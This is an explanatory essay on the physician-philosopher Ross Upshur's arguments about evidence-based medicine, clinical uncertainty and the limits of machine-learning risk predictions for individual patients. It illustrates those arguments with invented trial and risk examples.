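# Ross Upshur on clinical uncertainty and machine learning in medicine

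## Evidence and uncertainty in Upshur's work before machine learning

Ross Upshur (born 1958) is a Canadian physician and epidemiologist who works in family medicine and public health at the University of Toronto. He earned two degrees in philosophy before studying medicine at McMaster University, where he graduated in 1986, and he earned a master's in epidemiology in 1997. Since the late 1990s he has argued that research evidence, however good, does not settle what a doctor should do for a particular patient. He first directed this argument at evidence-based medicine (EBM), the movement to guide care by systematically appraised clinical research. From 2017 on, he applied related arguments to machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule for prediction from data instead of getting it from a programmer.

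### How evidence-based medicine works

EBM got its name in the early 1990s from a group at McMaster around the physicians David Sackett and Gordon Guyatt. Guyatt contrasted it with an old habit of medical teaching. *Evidence-Based Medicine* (2013), an editorial in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, reproduces a passage in which he wrote that clinicians had learned to take their problems to authority: "a textbook, an expert lecturer, or a local senior physician". The group's 1992 statement of its program, which Kelly (2018) quotes in *The need for a rationalist turn in evidence-based medicine*, also gave less weight to intuition, unsystematic experience, and reasoning from the mechanism of a disease to the drug that should treat it. The group said these were not sufficient grounds for a decision, but it did not ask doctors to give them up.

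Upshur (2013), in *A Call to Integrate Ethics and Evidence-Based Medicine*, divides evidence-based medicine into five steps. The doctor asks a focused question, searches the literature systematically, and appraises the research found for validity and relevance to the question. The doctor then applies the results in practice, integrating them with the patient's preferences and values. Finally, the doctor evaluates their own professional performance and how the decision turned out for the patient.

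A graded hierarchy of evidence supports all this, and the strength of a recommendation is supposed to follow from the grade. For most treatment decisions, the top places go to randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to the treatment or the comparison by chance, and to systematic reviews and meta-analyses, which collect such trials by an explicit method and pool their numbers. Observational studies rank lower, and one widely used version puts expert opinion and laboratory research at the bottom. Studies are ranked this way because of the risk of error. Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Evidence based medicine*, the editorial that gave EBM its standard definition, warned that non-experimental studies of treatments "routinely lead to false positive conclusions about efficacy". They confined the warning to treatment. They wrote that a doctor needs a cross-sectional study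 of patients who may have the disorder to judge a diagnostic test, and a study that follows patients from a common early point in the disease to judge a prognosis.

### What Upshur takes evidence to be

In the 2013 essay, Upshur complains that EBM's proponents seldom define "evidence". The closest he finds to a definition is from Brian Haynes, one of Sackett's co-authors, who takes it to mean systematic observations from certain types of research. Working from this definition, Upshur argues that such research mostly yields statistical estimates of how large an effect is, each with a range of uncertainty. These estimates are "claims to truth, but not necessarily true", and later findings can overturn or displace them. An effect that is probable in a group also may not occur in the patient at hand. Evidence is therefore a provisional starting point for thinking about what to do.

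Upshur had set out much of this more systematically thirteen years earlier. *Seven characteristics of medical evidence* (Upshur, 2000) describes evidence as provisional, defeasible (open to defeat by new findings), emergent, incomplete, constrained, collective and asymmetric. A later paper he wrote with Shawn Tracy explains that the constraints are ethical, economic and computational, and that evidence is asymmetric in that some health disciplines have far more of it than others. Toby Rogers quotes this passage in *Seven philosophical criticisms of Evidence-Based Medicine and evidence hierarchies*, a newsletter essay hostile to EBM. Upshur holds that the theory of knowledge that fits such evidence is fallibilism, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's doctrine that no item of our knowledge is ever beyond revision.

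In *Countering medical nihilism by reconnecting facts and values*, Upshur and Goldenberg (2020) use fallibilism to argue against scepticism about medical research. Their opponents are the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, known for the claim that most published research findings are false, and the philosopher Jacob Stegenga, who concludes that we should have little confidence in medical treatments generally. Upshur and Goldenberg accept most of the faults that these two find in the research, such as bias, small effects and conflicts of interest, but they reject the despair. They see no reason to expect incontrovertible truths from studies that use probabilistic methods. Patients need care in the meantime, and having low confidence in a treatment is different from having none.

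In the 2013 essay Upshur separates two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, the answer is in the literature but the doctor has not read it. EBM is a good remedy for this, since its first three steps are a procedure for finding and checking answers. Upshur thinks the second kind matters more, in which knowledge itself is incomplete because nobody has done the study or experts disagree about what the existing studies mean. Research gradually narrows the gaps, but he calls this an eternal undertaking, and a clinical decision cannot wait for it. Some gaps are permanent for moral reasons. As the statistician R. A. Fisher pointed out, nobody could run a randomised trial to measure the harm that cigarettes do.

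### A trial and a patient

An invented example shows the kind of gap in knowledge that a good trial leaves. Suppose that 10% of patients with some illness die within a year, and that a new drug reduces this to 7%. The absolute reduction is 3 percentage points, so doctors have to treat 1/0.03, or about 33, patients to prevent one death. If a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm recorded 100 deaths without the drug and 70 with it, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 0.6 to 5.4 points, so the number to treat could be as low as 18 or as high as 180. A trial ten times the size, with the same death rates, would narrow that range to between 27 and 45.

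A larger trial would still not identify the one patient in 33, because each patient either takes the drug or goes without, and nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person. Nor can the trial show how many people the drug saves. The death rates would be the same if it saved three patients per hundred and killed none, or if it saved eight and killed five through side effects. Upshur makes the same point in a passage of his 2005 essay that Rogers quotes. He writes that a doctor may know that a drug beats placebo on average, give it to a patient who has the right condition, and find that it does nothing for that patient or does harm. He calls the problem apparently irreducible, which may be too strong. If the people whom the drug harms share some feature that doctors can measure, such as poor kidney function, further research can find it and split the group. Each split still leaves smaller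 groups with their own averages, and how far the splitting can go is an empirical question.

Upshur also draws a practical conclusion in that essay that goes too far. He writes that trials and meta-analyses give a "provisional warrant" (the drug may work) and have "no compelling epistemic or moral force". The first phrase is right, but the second does not follow from it. Not knowing which of the 33 patients will benefit is no reason to withhold the drug from all of them. If the drug is cheap and its side effects are mild, that uncertainty is a reason to offer it to everyone in the group. A doctor who knows nothing else relevant about a patient and still prefers a 90% chance of survival to a 93% chance owes that patient an explanation. Upshur's phrase about a point of departure is better. If a patient is 88 years old, the drug causes daily nausea, and she cares most about a last summer at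 home, the three-point difference is still a reason to take the drug, but it has to be weighed against considerations that the trial did not measure.

How much evidence is enough depends on such considerations too. The invented trial has a p-value of about 0.016, so if the drug did nothing, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 16 times in a thousand. The result meets the conventional threshold of 0.05 but not the threshold of 0.005 that Daniel Benjamin and colleagues proposed in 2018 for claims of new discoveries. As Upshur and Goldenberg recall, Upshur had argued in 2001 that any single threshold is both too lax and too restrictive. For example, a cheap and safe treatment may be worth trying on evidence that falls short of 0.05. Upshur and Goldenberg connect this argument with what philosophers call inductive risk, the idea that the standard of proof for a hypothesis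 should depend on the harm that would follow from wrongly accepting or rejecting it. On that view, deciding whether a finding is established requires a prior judgement about what matters to people.

### Does medicine need a base?

In *If not evidence, then what?*, Upshur (2002) challenges the word "based" in evidence-based medicine (EBM). He asks whether evidence is a sufficient base for health care, what else might serve as one, and whether medicine needs a base at all. He argues that EBM is linked to foundationalism, the theory that some justified beliefs need no support from other beliefs and all the rest depend on them. Ghinea (2020), in *A return to reasonableness and virtue in medical epistemology*, states the position Upshur is addressing, that evidence is the "base" on which all clinical decisions should stand. Upshur wanted several perspectives on medicine instead of one foundation.

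In his work with Goldenberg, Upshur objected that scientific findings are always provisional, so EBM is wrong to treat them as a basis for fixed belief. This objection works against a foundationalist who demands certainty, but has much less force against a modest foundationalist, who asks only that basic beliefs support the rest until something defeats them. A modest foundationalist can therefore agree with what Upshur wrote about provisional evidence. Upshur (2014) took up the modest version in *Does medicine need a base?*, a reply to criticism from Miles Little. He tried to make amends for the confusion caused by his use of "emergent", but he stood by his critique, whether the proposed foundation was evidence or values, and suggested that medicine might do best to stop worrying about foundations entirely.

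It is also doubtful that EBM is foundationalist. In *Challenging the epistemological foundations of EBM*, Katrina Hutchison and Wendy Rogers read it as a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The founders' own words fit this reading better. Sackett and his co-authors recommend systematic reviews of trials because these are "so much less likely to mislead us", which is a claim about error rates. Hutchison and Rogers approve of this reliabilism but use it to argue against a narrow use of the hierarchy, since reliable ways of producing medical knowledge may exist outside formal research.

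Upshur's 2005 essay, *Looking for Rules in a World of Exceptions*, depends less on the label. He wrote it as a clinician and teacher who had spent a decade trying to apply EBM, and he concedes that EBM is not a philosophical doctrine and that its originators have mostly avoided theory. But the originators do offer EBM as a normative guide to being a better physician. By saying how doctors ought to reason, they commit themselves to a view of what good reasoning is, and they can be asked to defend it.

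### EBM's reply

EBM's founders had answered the charge that it treats everyone as the average patient before Upshur published any of these essays. Sackett and colleagues wrote in 1996 that research evidence "can inform, but can never replace, individual clinical expertise", and that this expertise decides whether the evidence applies to the patient. Without it, they warned, practice risks becoming "tyrannised by evidence", because even excellent research may be wrong for an individual patient. They also promised that EBM's advocates would join clinicians who feared cookbook medicine in opposing it. Their answer is conclusive, at least as far as the doctrine goes, and Upshur's own list of the five steps includes the patient's values.

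Working doctors did not see much of a conflict either. Tracy, Dantas and Upshur interviewed 15 Canadian family physicians for *Evidence-based medicine in primary care* and found that they mainly welcomed EBM. One of them nonetheless objected to the treatment of millions of people in the same way because it works for 90% of them, and asked: "What if I'm one of the other 10 percent?" The researchers had picked the 15 from among doctors who had answered a national survey, so the interviews are good evidence that such doubts exist and poor evidence of how common they are. Upshur himself took the harder line in print. In 2013 Upshur and Tracy argued the affirmative in a journal debate under the title *Is evidence-based medicine overrated in family medicine?*

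Djulbegovic, Guyatt and Ashcroft (2009) answered the philosophical criticism in *Epistemologic Inquiries in Evidence-Based Medicine*. They reviewed the main theories of scientific knowledge and concluded that EBM draws on all of them and has no rigorous epistemological stance. They describe it as "a continuously evolving heuristic structure for optimizing clinical practice", not a new theory of medicine. If they are right, the charge of foundationalism fails. The 2005 argument still stands, though, because a heuristic that ranks some evidence above other evidence, and that medical schools teach as the right way to practise, is a norm regardless of its makers' philosophical views.

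Djulbegovic and his co-authors also say that evidence can serve as a neutral arbiter between competing views. One reply, drawn from Upshur's 2013 essay, is that the values of whoever chose a trial's question influenced that choice. Drawing on work by Ian Kerridge and colleagues, Upshur adds that outcomes which are hard to measure are given less weight or left out. In the invented trial, the investigators counted deaths at one year. If they had counted days at home instead, the drug might have looked worse. Evidence can be neutral between two answers to a question even if the choice of question was slanted, so both sides can be right here, but that neutrality helps the 88-year-old less than it first appears to.

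The most durable part of Upshur's criticism concerns the fourth step, in which the doctor integrates evidence with everything else. Sackett and colleagues leave this to expertise but say little about how doctors do it. Kelly, who is sympathetic to EBM, draws the same conclusion from the movement's history, arguing that the founders wrote rules for reading research but none for clinical judgement, and did not acknowledge that applying a rule itself requires judgement. *Revisiting the Epistemological Foundations of Evidence-Based Medicine*, a more recent defence by Zanini, Pacheco and colleagues, brings EBM close to Upshur's position. It holds that moving from population estimates to individual decisions requires reasoning that observation alone cannot supply, and counts this step as part of EBM.

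His own account of the step is also thin. *Meaning and measurement*, which he wrote with Elizabeth VanDenKerkhof and Vivek Goel, proposes a wider range of what should count as evidence, sorted by whether it is quantitative or qualitative and whether it is general or personal. A trial result would be quantitative and general, a patient's own run of blood pressure readings quantitative and personal, and her description of what the nausea does to her days qualitative and personal. The scheme includes her description as evidence but doesn't establish how much it should count against three percentage points of survival. For the weighing itself, Upshur turns in the 2013 essay to virtues such as curiosity, courage, honesty and humility, which are supposed to lead to practical wisdom, the capacity to decide what is best in a particular situation that no rule fully covers. He calls this a promising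 direction but does not work through a case in which a doctor with these virtues decides differently from a conscientious doctor who follows the five steps.

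## What Upshur says algorithms can and cannot know about a patient

In *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and the potential impacts on the practice*, written for the College of Family Physicians of Canada, Upshur (2019) readily accepts that machine learning may diagnose some conditions and predict some outcomes as well as an individual doctor, or better. He writes that such software distils published research and the outcomes of millions of patient encounters. He thinks family physicians should welcome it, "but only to the extent that it demonstrates benefits to patients and communities".

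Accuracy alone does not meet that condition. A program that finds more disease helps nobody if doctors have no treatment to offer, or if the extra cases would never have caused trouble. Upshur expected that people would tout proxy outcomes as evidence of benefit, and he wanted doctors to examine the new tools as closely as they examine drugs. He saw electronic medical records as a warning. Their promoters promised doctors a lighter workload, but doctors spent more time at screens, often to the detriment of their patients.

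EBM taught doctors to make this demand, and Upshur openly borrows its methods. He asks for critical appraisal, the third of EBM's five steps, to cover health technology as well. He recommends reading a study that found triage software from the company Babylon comparable to British doctors "to sharpen one's critical appraisal skills". This is a better position than his 2005 remark that trials have no compelling force. A good trial still does not settle how to treat an individual patient, but a tool needs evidence of benefit to justify its use in the clinic.

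### Statistical and interpretive reasoning

Upshur worked out most of his objections with Benjamin Chin-Yee, a Toronto physician. *Clinical judgement in the era of big data and predictive analytics* (Chin-Yee and Upshur, 2018) contrasts mathematical, data-driven approaches to clinical judgement with those based on the patient's narrative and the doctor's virtues, and argues for using both. Chin-Yee and Upshur develop the contrast in *L'impact de l'intelligence artificielle sur le jugement clinique* (2020), the French edition of a briefing for the Canadian charity AMS Healthcare.

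Statistical reasoning works from measured variables and their frequencies in groups of patients. Risk scores and machine learning both do this, and Chin-Yee and Upshur regard machine learning as an extension of older statistical methods. Interpretive reasoning works from the patient's story, values and circumstances. Chin-Yee and Upshur compare this division to the psychologist Paul Meehl's distinction between clinical and statistical prediction. They report, without disputing it, Meehl's conclusion that reasoning with a mathematical model is better than reasoning without one. They think doctors can no longer rely on intuition alone, but can't rely on quantitative methods alone either.

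Some tasks require more interpretation than others. Software can read a bacterial culture and report it as positive, and most doctors will accept the report without asking what produced it. To choose an antibiotic, the doctor also has to consider the patient's allergies, immune system and failing organs, along with the risk of breeding resistant bacteria. Chin-Yee and Upshur's example is weaker than it seems, because a statistical tool could also take measured variables such as allergies and kidney function into account. Their argument is stronger for a patient who has to choose between treatments with different aims, such as living longer and staying at home.

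AMS Healthcare's briefing *The impact of artificial intelligence on clinical judgment* defines clinical judgement broadly, as the reasoning and actions by which clinicians present diagnoses, treatment options and prognoses to their patients. By this definition, a program that only outputs a probability cannot exercise judgement, however accurate it becomes, because it does not present anything to a patient. The briefing's main message, a forecast that AI will support doctors' judgement without replacing it, therefore follows partly from this definition. The definition covers many tasks, and which of them a machine can take over remains an open question.

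### The three problems

Chin-Yee and Upshur (2019), in *Three Problems with Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, complain that people rarely examine the philosophical assumptions behind medical AI. They raise three difficulties:

- The "epistemological-ontological problem" is that big data and measurement are theory-laden. What gets into a dataset depends on earlier ideas about what exists and what is worth recording.
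- The "epistemological-logical problem" is that algorithms have inherent limits, which lead to trouble with reliability and interpretability.
- The "phenomenological problem" is that nobody can reduce human experience to quantitative data.

Engineers can measure a model's reliability and may improve it, but the claims about theory and experience are meant to hold for any model, however good. In the AMS briefing, Chin-Yee and Upshur make the point about experience more cautiously. They write that values and goals are hard to represent as inputs, so big-data methods leave out much of medicine's qualitative information. If values and goals are only hard to represent, later methods may represent them easily, which would be impossible if they were irreducible.

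Algorithms can also be useful even if a patient is irreducible to data. Doctors use blood pressure readings, which don't capture everything about a patient's circulation. The missing information matters for a decision only if it would have changed that decision.

### A diagnosis that doctors dispute

Theory-ladenness is easiest to see when doctors disagree on a diagnosis. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Reducing Uncertainty in Medicine* (Alli, Hossain and colleagues, 2024), which Upshur co-wrote, describes an 85-year-old woman with a headache, a pulsating artery at the temple and normal blood tests for inflammation. One emergency doctor may give her steroids for giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness, while another may think she is unlikely to have it. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that doctors have no agreed definition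 of the disease.

Suppose two hospitals each see 1,000 patients like her. Doctors at the first diagnose giant cell arteritis in 600 of them, and doctors at the second, who use a stricter definition, diagnose it in 300. A model trained on the first hospital's records will give such a patient a probability of 60%, and a model trained on the second's will give her 30%. Each model will pass a test against its own hospital's records, because its prediction matches the rate of diagnosis there. A model trained on the pooled records will give her 45%, which matches neither hospital's rate.

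Data from ten times as many patients would make both figures more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together. Each model estimates how often the doctors at one hospital write down the diagnosis. Someone has to define the disease before either estimate can be converted into the probability that the woman has it.

The worry predates the 2019 paper. *Big data need big theory too* (Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield, 2016) argued that pure big-data methods do not give conceptual accounts of the processes people apply them to. *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine* (Federico Cabitza and colleagues, 2017) warned about the uncertainty in the medical observations that models learn from.

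Developers can reduce the problem by choosing more reliable labels. Chin-Yee and Upshur describe a skin cancer system whose developers labelled training images as benign or malignant using biopsy results, which are much more reliable than a doctor's impression. Biopsies would help less with giant cell arteritis because they can miss the inflamed stretch of artery, so someone has to decide whether a negative result rules out the disease.

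But trials and doctors have the same problem. Investigators who test a steroid for giant cell arteritis have to decide who has it before they can enrol anyone, and the two emergency doctors learned their definitions from other people. *An AI for diseases or a sick AI*, a 2026 paper, similarly argues that AI models and epidemiological studies of millions of patient records both find patterns that often have no basis in biology. Upshur can hardly reject this reply, since he argued in 2013 that values influence which questions researchers study in trials. Theory-ladenness shows that no amount of data makes theory unnecessary, but it gives us no reason to trust a doctor's opinion over a model's.

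Practical differences remain, and not all of them favour the doctor. A published trial normally lists its entry criteria, so readers can check which definition the investigators used, whereas a model built from routine records reflects the habits of whoever filled them in. But a developer who notices the problem can relabel all 2,000 records under one definition and retrain the model, which nobody can do with a doctor's twenty years of experience.

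### The Stanford mortality model

The example that Chin-Yee and Upshur discuss at most length is a model that predicts death, and doctors seldom disagree about whether a patient has died. In *Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning*, Avati, Jung and colleagues (2017) used deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, to predict from hospital patients' electronic records who would die from any cause within 3 to 12 months. They wanted to find patients whom doctors might otherwise overlook and who would benefit from palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness and helps patients plan.

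The team treated death as a proxy for who would benefit from palliative care, as Clinical Research News' *Deep Learning In The Clinic* (2017) reported. Slides by a team member, *Improving Palliative Care Using Patient Level Prediction* (Shah, 2017), suggest why. Of the 131,006 deceased patients counted in the slides, only 4,657 (3.55%) had the billing code for palliative care. A model trained on those codes would have missed the same people the doctors overlooked.

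Predicting death avoids that mistake, but it is also an imperfect measure of who needs palliative care. A patient facing years of severe pain may need that care despite a low risk of dying within the year. Whether a patient died is beyond dispute, but choosing death as the label was still a judgement about what matters.

The hospital's palliative care physician Stephanie Harman receives a daily list of newly admitted patients whose predicted probability of dying in the next 3 to 12 months is at least 90%, according to Next Avenue's *Artificial Intelligence That Helps Doctors Predict When Patients Will Die*. She reviews their records and advises patients on palliative care.

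Suppose the 88-year-old woman with the nauseating drug appears on this list with a probability of 90%. If the model's predictions match what happens, about nine in ten patients with that figure will die within the window. The University of Maryland School of Public Health reports that palliative care workers interviewed by the researcher Mika Hamer and her team agreed that such tools help predict more accurately how long someone has to live, although they also had deep concerns. But the 90% figure doesn't show whether the woman has four months or eleven, what she will die of, or how much of the time she could spend at home.

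Chin-Yee and Upshur distinguish this kind of prediction from prognostication. They take the idea from John Thomas and colleagues, who want to revive a Hippocratic view of prognosis in which the doctor helps the patient make sense of where the illness is heading. In this invented case, the doctor might explain that the woman's heart has been failing for two years, that each hospital stay has left her weaker, and that the coming summer will probably be better than the autumn. The woman might then stop the drug and go home. The doctor also has to judge whether to raise the subject today, whether the 90% figure would help or only frighten her, and how to explain that the forecast is wrong for about one patient in ten. Chin-Yee and Upshur think the answers to such questions will not come in the form of algorithms.

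Thomas and colleagues want prognosis to cover outcomes other than death, and they want doctors to revise it as circumstances change. Both are still prediction, since a model could forecast days at home as well as death and update the forecast every morning. Prognostication goes beyond prediction when the doctor explains the illness to this woman, relates it to what she wants, and chooses when to do so.

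At Stanford, the prediction was meant to start such conversations. In Stanford Medicine's *How AI can improve end of life care* (2018), Harman explains that the model ideally finds patients who are sicker than the staff realise and "gives us an excuse" to ask what matters most to them. Stanford Medicine's *Use of Machine Learning, EHR Design and Reporting to Increase Advance Care Planning Conversations* (2023) describes a later project in which the hospital used machine learning, along with changes to its electronic records and reporting, to increase advance care planning.

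Harman's excuse filled a real gap. According to Shah's slides, 7.5 to 8% of US hospital admissions need palliative care but only 3.4% get it, so more than half of the need is unmet. Chin-Yee and Upshur compare the algorithm with a doctor who prognosticates well, but many of these patients probably had doctors who never raised the subject. For them, a crude prediction that prompts a conversation may be more useful than a careful account of what it should cover.

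### What carries over from the critique of EBM

Chin-Yee and Upshur themselves draw the main link between machine learning and EBM in the AMS briefing, where they class both as statistical approaches and argue that a clinician has to interpret the output of either one for a particular patient. In support, they quote the sentence from Sackett's 1996 editorial that evidence can never replace clinical expertise. EBM's founders had used that sentence to answer critics like Upshur.

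Other links between Upshur's earlier and later work are inferred. In 2013 he complained that researchers neglect outcomes that are hard to measure, which resembles the later complaint that values are hard to enter into a model. In both periods he relies on practical wisdom for the final decision, and he is no more specific later about how it works.

In an undated podcast interview, Concepts with Shawn Whatley's *#58 Ross Upshur*, Whatley asked Upshur whether most doctors are logical positivists, roughly people who accept as knowledge only logic and what observation can verify. Upshur replied that the doctrine had been discarded long ago as philosophy, but "It's the self understanding of our profession". His answer suggests why he thinks numbers are appealing. If he is right, this way of thinking would lead doctors to overrate both trial results and risk scores.

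Unlike machine learning, EBM set out to make clinical reasoning explicit, so that anyone could see what went into a decision and how it affected the recommendation. In the Wells score for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), for example, a heart rate above 100 adds 1.5 points, and the doctor's opinion that an embolism is at least as likely as any other diagnosis adds 3. A patient with both scores 4.5, which is above the cut-off of 4 for a likely embolism. Without the doctor's opinion, the score would be 1.5. Chin-Yee and Upshur point out that the rule contains a subjective judgement, but a colleague can see where it entered and how much difference it made.

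A doctor who asks which factors led to a deep learning model's prediction may get no usable answer. Chin-Yee and Upshur quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who explains that such a network typically combines a huge number of weak regularities in the data, through layers of patterns whose meaning depends on patterns in other layers.

Chin-Yee and Upshur overstate the contrast when they write that evidence-based medicine enters data into predefined algorithms while machine learning develops algorithms from data. The weights in the Wells score also came from patient data, through a regression. The difference is that the Wells score is short enough to print on a card. Some machine learning models are also easy to read, and Chin-Yee and Upshur acknowledge that intelligibility varies from one algorithm to another. The objection that explicit rules are lost therefore applies to deep learning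 in particular.

### Upshur's later view

Alli and colleagues are more hopeful about AI in their 2024 paper than Upshur was in his earlier work. They divide medical uncertainty into reducible uncertainty, which new knowledge can remove, and irreducible uncertainty, which it cannot. In 2013, Upshur had instead distinguished between answers that a doctor has not read and answers that nobody has yet. Most uncertainty of either kind would count as reducible under the 2024 division.

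Alli and colleagues expect AI to reduce this uncertainty. It could speed up research on diseases, take over note-taking so that doctors have more time to listen, and collect facts that patients are reluctant to tell a person. They cite neural networks that classify skin cancers about as accurately as dermatologists, and a triage tool that is 27% more accurate than the average nurse.

Two of their claims fit badly with the 2019 paper. They see being "data-driven rather than assumption-driven" as an advantage of AI tools, and they suggest that AI could help with disagreements between doctors by giving recommendations that do not depend on any doctor's beliefs or biases. Their example of giant cell arteritis counts against both claims. A model trained on the first hospital's records would reproduce its doctors' opinions, and a doctor at the second hospital would have no reason to regard the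 model as neutral. They acknowledge part of this problem when they warn that AI tools may perpetuate racial bias in the data and that every model of a disease remains an approximation.

It is hard to tell whether Upshur had changed his mind. Alli and Hossain wrote the first draft, Upshur and the neurosurgeon Sunit Das revised it substantively, and all four approved the result. The remark about assumptions may be a co-author's wording that Upshur accepted. Other parts of the paper continue his earlier work, including its claim that AI may reduce but never eliminate the uncertainty in inferring an individual's probability from a group's.

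The emphasis changed between 2019 and 2024. In 2019 Upshur urged family doctors to be "wise enough to step away" from a technology when they have no clear evidence that it works. The 2024 paper calls doctors' concerns about AI valid, but it proposes teaching medical students and residents to use AI tools, partly to increase uptake.

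## What a predicted risk says about one patient

According to the 2024 paper, AI can never eliminate the uncertainty in moving from a group's probability to an individual's. That claim rests on the single-case problem, which is how to interpret a group's probability for one of its members. Upshur had already raised this problem in medicine in *A short note on probability in clinical medicine* (2013), where he observed that doctors constantly make claims about probability, yet few people had examined how clinical events relate to the available interpretations of it. He reviewed the main interpretations, concluded that applying them to clinical events without question causes significant problems, and suggested looking for other ways to understand uncertainty in medicine.

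The invented drug trial raised this problem for the effects of treatment. A risk score raises it before anyone has treated anything.

### Three readings of a 20% risk

If a model gives a woman a 20% risk of a heart attack within ten years, a frequentist takes the figure to mean that 20 in 100 patients who resemble her in the respects the model measures have a heart attack in that time. A strict frequentist can say only that the woman herself will either have one or not. The physicist D. M. Appleby thinks frequentists cannot hold this position consistently. Appleby argues in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing* that anyone who predicts a coin's future tosses from its past ones assumes that the probability of heads stays the same from toss to toss, which makes sense only if each toss has a probability.

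On the propensity reading, 20% measures a real tendency in the woman's body, just as a 100-faced die with 20 red faces has a tendency to land on red. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, argues that evidence-based medicine tacitly adopts this reading. When doctors say that a statin lowers a patient's risk, they mean that the pill changes something in the patient, not in anyone's beliefs. Fuller objects that heart attacks come from plaques and clots, and it is far from obvious that these work by chance. If they don't, every patient's propensity is 0% or 100%, and 20% is an average that no patient has. Fuller also objects that epidemiologists count outcomes in a population and never examine the tendency in this woman, as we could examine a die to learn its tendency.

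Fuller prefers to read the figure as a degree of belief. Someone with a 20% belief that the woman will have a heart attack should pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if she does. This is the Bayesian reply to the single-case problem, and a good one, because people can have beliefs about single events. If the doctor knows only that the woman comes from a population in which 20 in 100 have a heart attack, 20% is the rational degree of belief, even if the state of her arteries already determines whether she will have one. Giaretta and Chiffi take a similar view of diagnosis in *Varieties of Probability in Clinical Diagnosis*, where they read a clinician's probability for a particular case as a personal level of confidence that statistics ought to inform.

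The Bayesian reading also explains how a doctor should revise a predicted risk. A 20% risk is odds of 1 to 4. If the doctor learns of a symptom that is three times as common in patients who go on to have a heart attack as in those who don't, the odds become 3 to 4, a risk of about 43%. In *Priors and Prejudice*, Upshur (1999) compared Bayesian probability with the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's view that all understanding starts from prior expectations, and found in Gadamer a provocative model of clinical reasoning. His 2013 objection is to the *unquestioned* use of probability, and a Bayesian can agree with that.

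Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, objects to Fuller that the Bayesian reply still leaves the doctor to find the right number. A person may belong to a population with a 3% risk of heart attack and also be a diabetic, a smoker or an athlete, and each of these groups has its own frequency. If nobody has studied diabetic athletes, the doctor has no frequency for them, and calling the risk a degree of belief does not supply one. Fuller concedes that part of the problem remains, but his proposal does prevent the mistake of treating the 20% as a measurement of the patient.

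### Calibration and the reference class

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of some event, and 200 of them have it. The model is calibrated for these patients, since the predicted risk matches the observed frequency. Now suppose the patients also have a blood test that the model does not use. Of the 500 with a normal result, 25 (5%) have the event, and of the 500 with an abnormal result, 175 (35%) do. The 20% prediction is therefore too high for patients with a normal result and too low for those with an abnormal one, even though it is correct for the group as a whole.

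Calibration therefore does not determine an individual's risk. The model gave the same figure to two kinds of patient, although one was seven times as likely as the other to have the event. Comparing its predictions with the overall outcome would not reveal this difference. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, they will treat all 1,000 patients, including 500 whose actual risk is below 10%.

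A model that also used the blood test would predict risks of 5% and 35%. It would be calibrated too, and better at telling patients apart. The usual measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the event than to one who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Among these 1,000 patients, the AUC would rise from 0.5, which is no better than chance, to about 0.73. The example therefore does not show that statistical prediction has reached its limit, and anyone who uses it against algorithms has to explain why the developers could not add the test.

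Developers cannot keep adding variables forever, though. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) sees no reason to expect that a patient's risk will settle at a final value as we take more facts into account, and little evidence that it does, because the group of people who match the patient shrinks until only the patient is left. Twenty yes-or-no variables define more than a million kinds of patient, so a hospital's 100,000 records cannot include most of them. A model fills the gaps with assumptions, for example that diabetes raises the odds of a heart attack by the same factor in athletes as in everyone else.

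Dawid does keep part of the idea of individual risk. He asks that forecasts be calibrated both overall and in every subgroup that the forecaster's information can pick out. If two sets of forecasts use the same information and both pass this test, they must converge as cases accumulate. A woman's risk given her age, sex and blood test can thus have a correct value, even if she has no correct risk independent of such information. However, such forecasts may not exist, and they usually can't be computed.

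The 20% alone also doesn't indicate whether another test would change it. In the invented example one would, but for another patient there may be no known test that would help. In *CURE-AI*, Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026) propose software that would request the missing test in the first case and advise against further testing in the second. The idea is sensible, but they have not yet tried it out.

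### Equally accurate models that disagree

Models that use the same information can give the same patient different risks. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built five models to detect deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. They had data on 6,087 patients with suspicious symptoms, 1,146 of whom had a clot. All five used the same six facts about each patient, including age, cancer and a blood test. An ordinary logistic regression, a "ridge" regression that shrinks the weights, and a neural network all had an AUC of 0.84.

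For one randomly selected patient, however, the ridge regression gave a risk of 2.8%, the neural network 1.2% and the ordinary regression 1.1%. Doctors commonly use a threshold of 2%, so this patient would count as a possible case only under the ridge regression.

The models all used the same six patient characteristics, so a missing variable doesn't explain their disagreement. By Dawid's reasoning, at least one model is wrong about how often patients with those characteristics have a clot, and enough data would show which. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* mentions a method that uses such disagreements to find and correct the faulty model. The AUC cannot show this error because it only measures how well a model ranks patients. A calibration plot may not show it either. Yusufujiang and colleagues judged the neural network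 well calibrated, but about 5% of the patients it placed below the 2% threshold had a clot.

Models that perform about equally well overall can disagree about many patients. In *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026) trained five models to predict death among covid-19 patients from five Brazilian hospitals. Each model had an AUC of 0.85 or 0.86. All five made the correct prediction for 66.5% of the test patients and the same wrong prediction for 11.5%. For the other 22%, the prediction depended on the choice of model.

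Even models built by the same method can give different predictions for the same case. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models to classify medical images, in sets of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of one layer. Predictions conflicted on 1.2% of the blood cell images in the most stable set and on 50% of the breast ultrasounds in the least stable. More accurate models had fewer conflicts. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest using several models together and passing a case to an expert when their predictions conflict.

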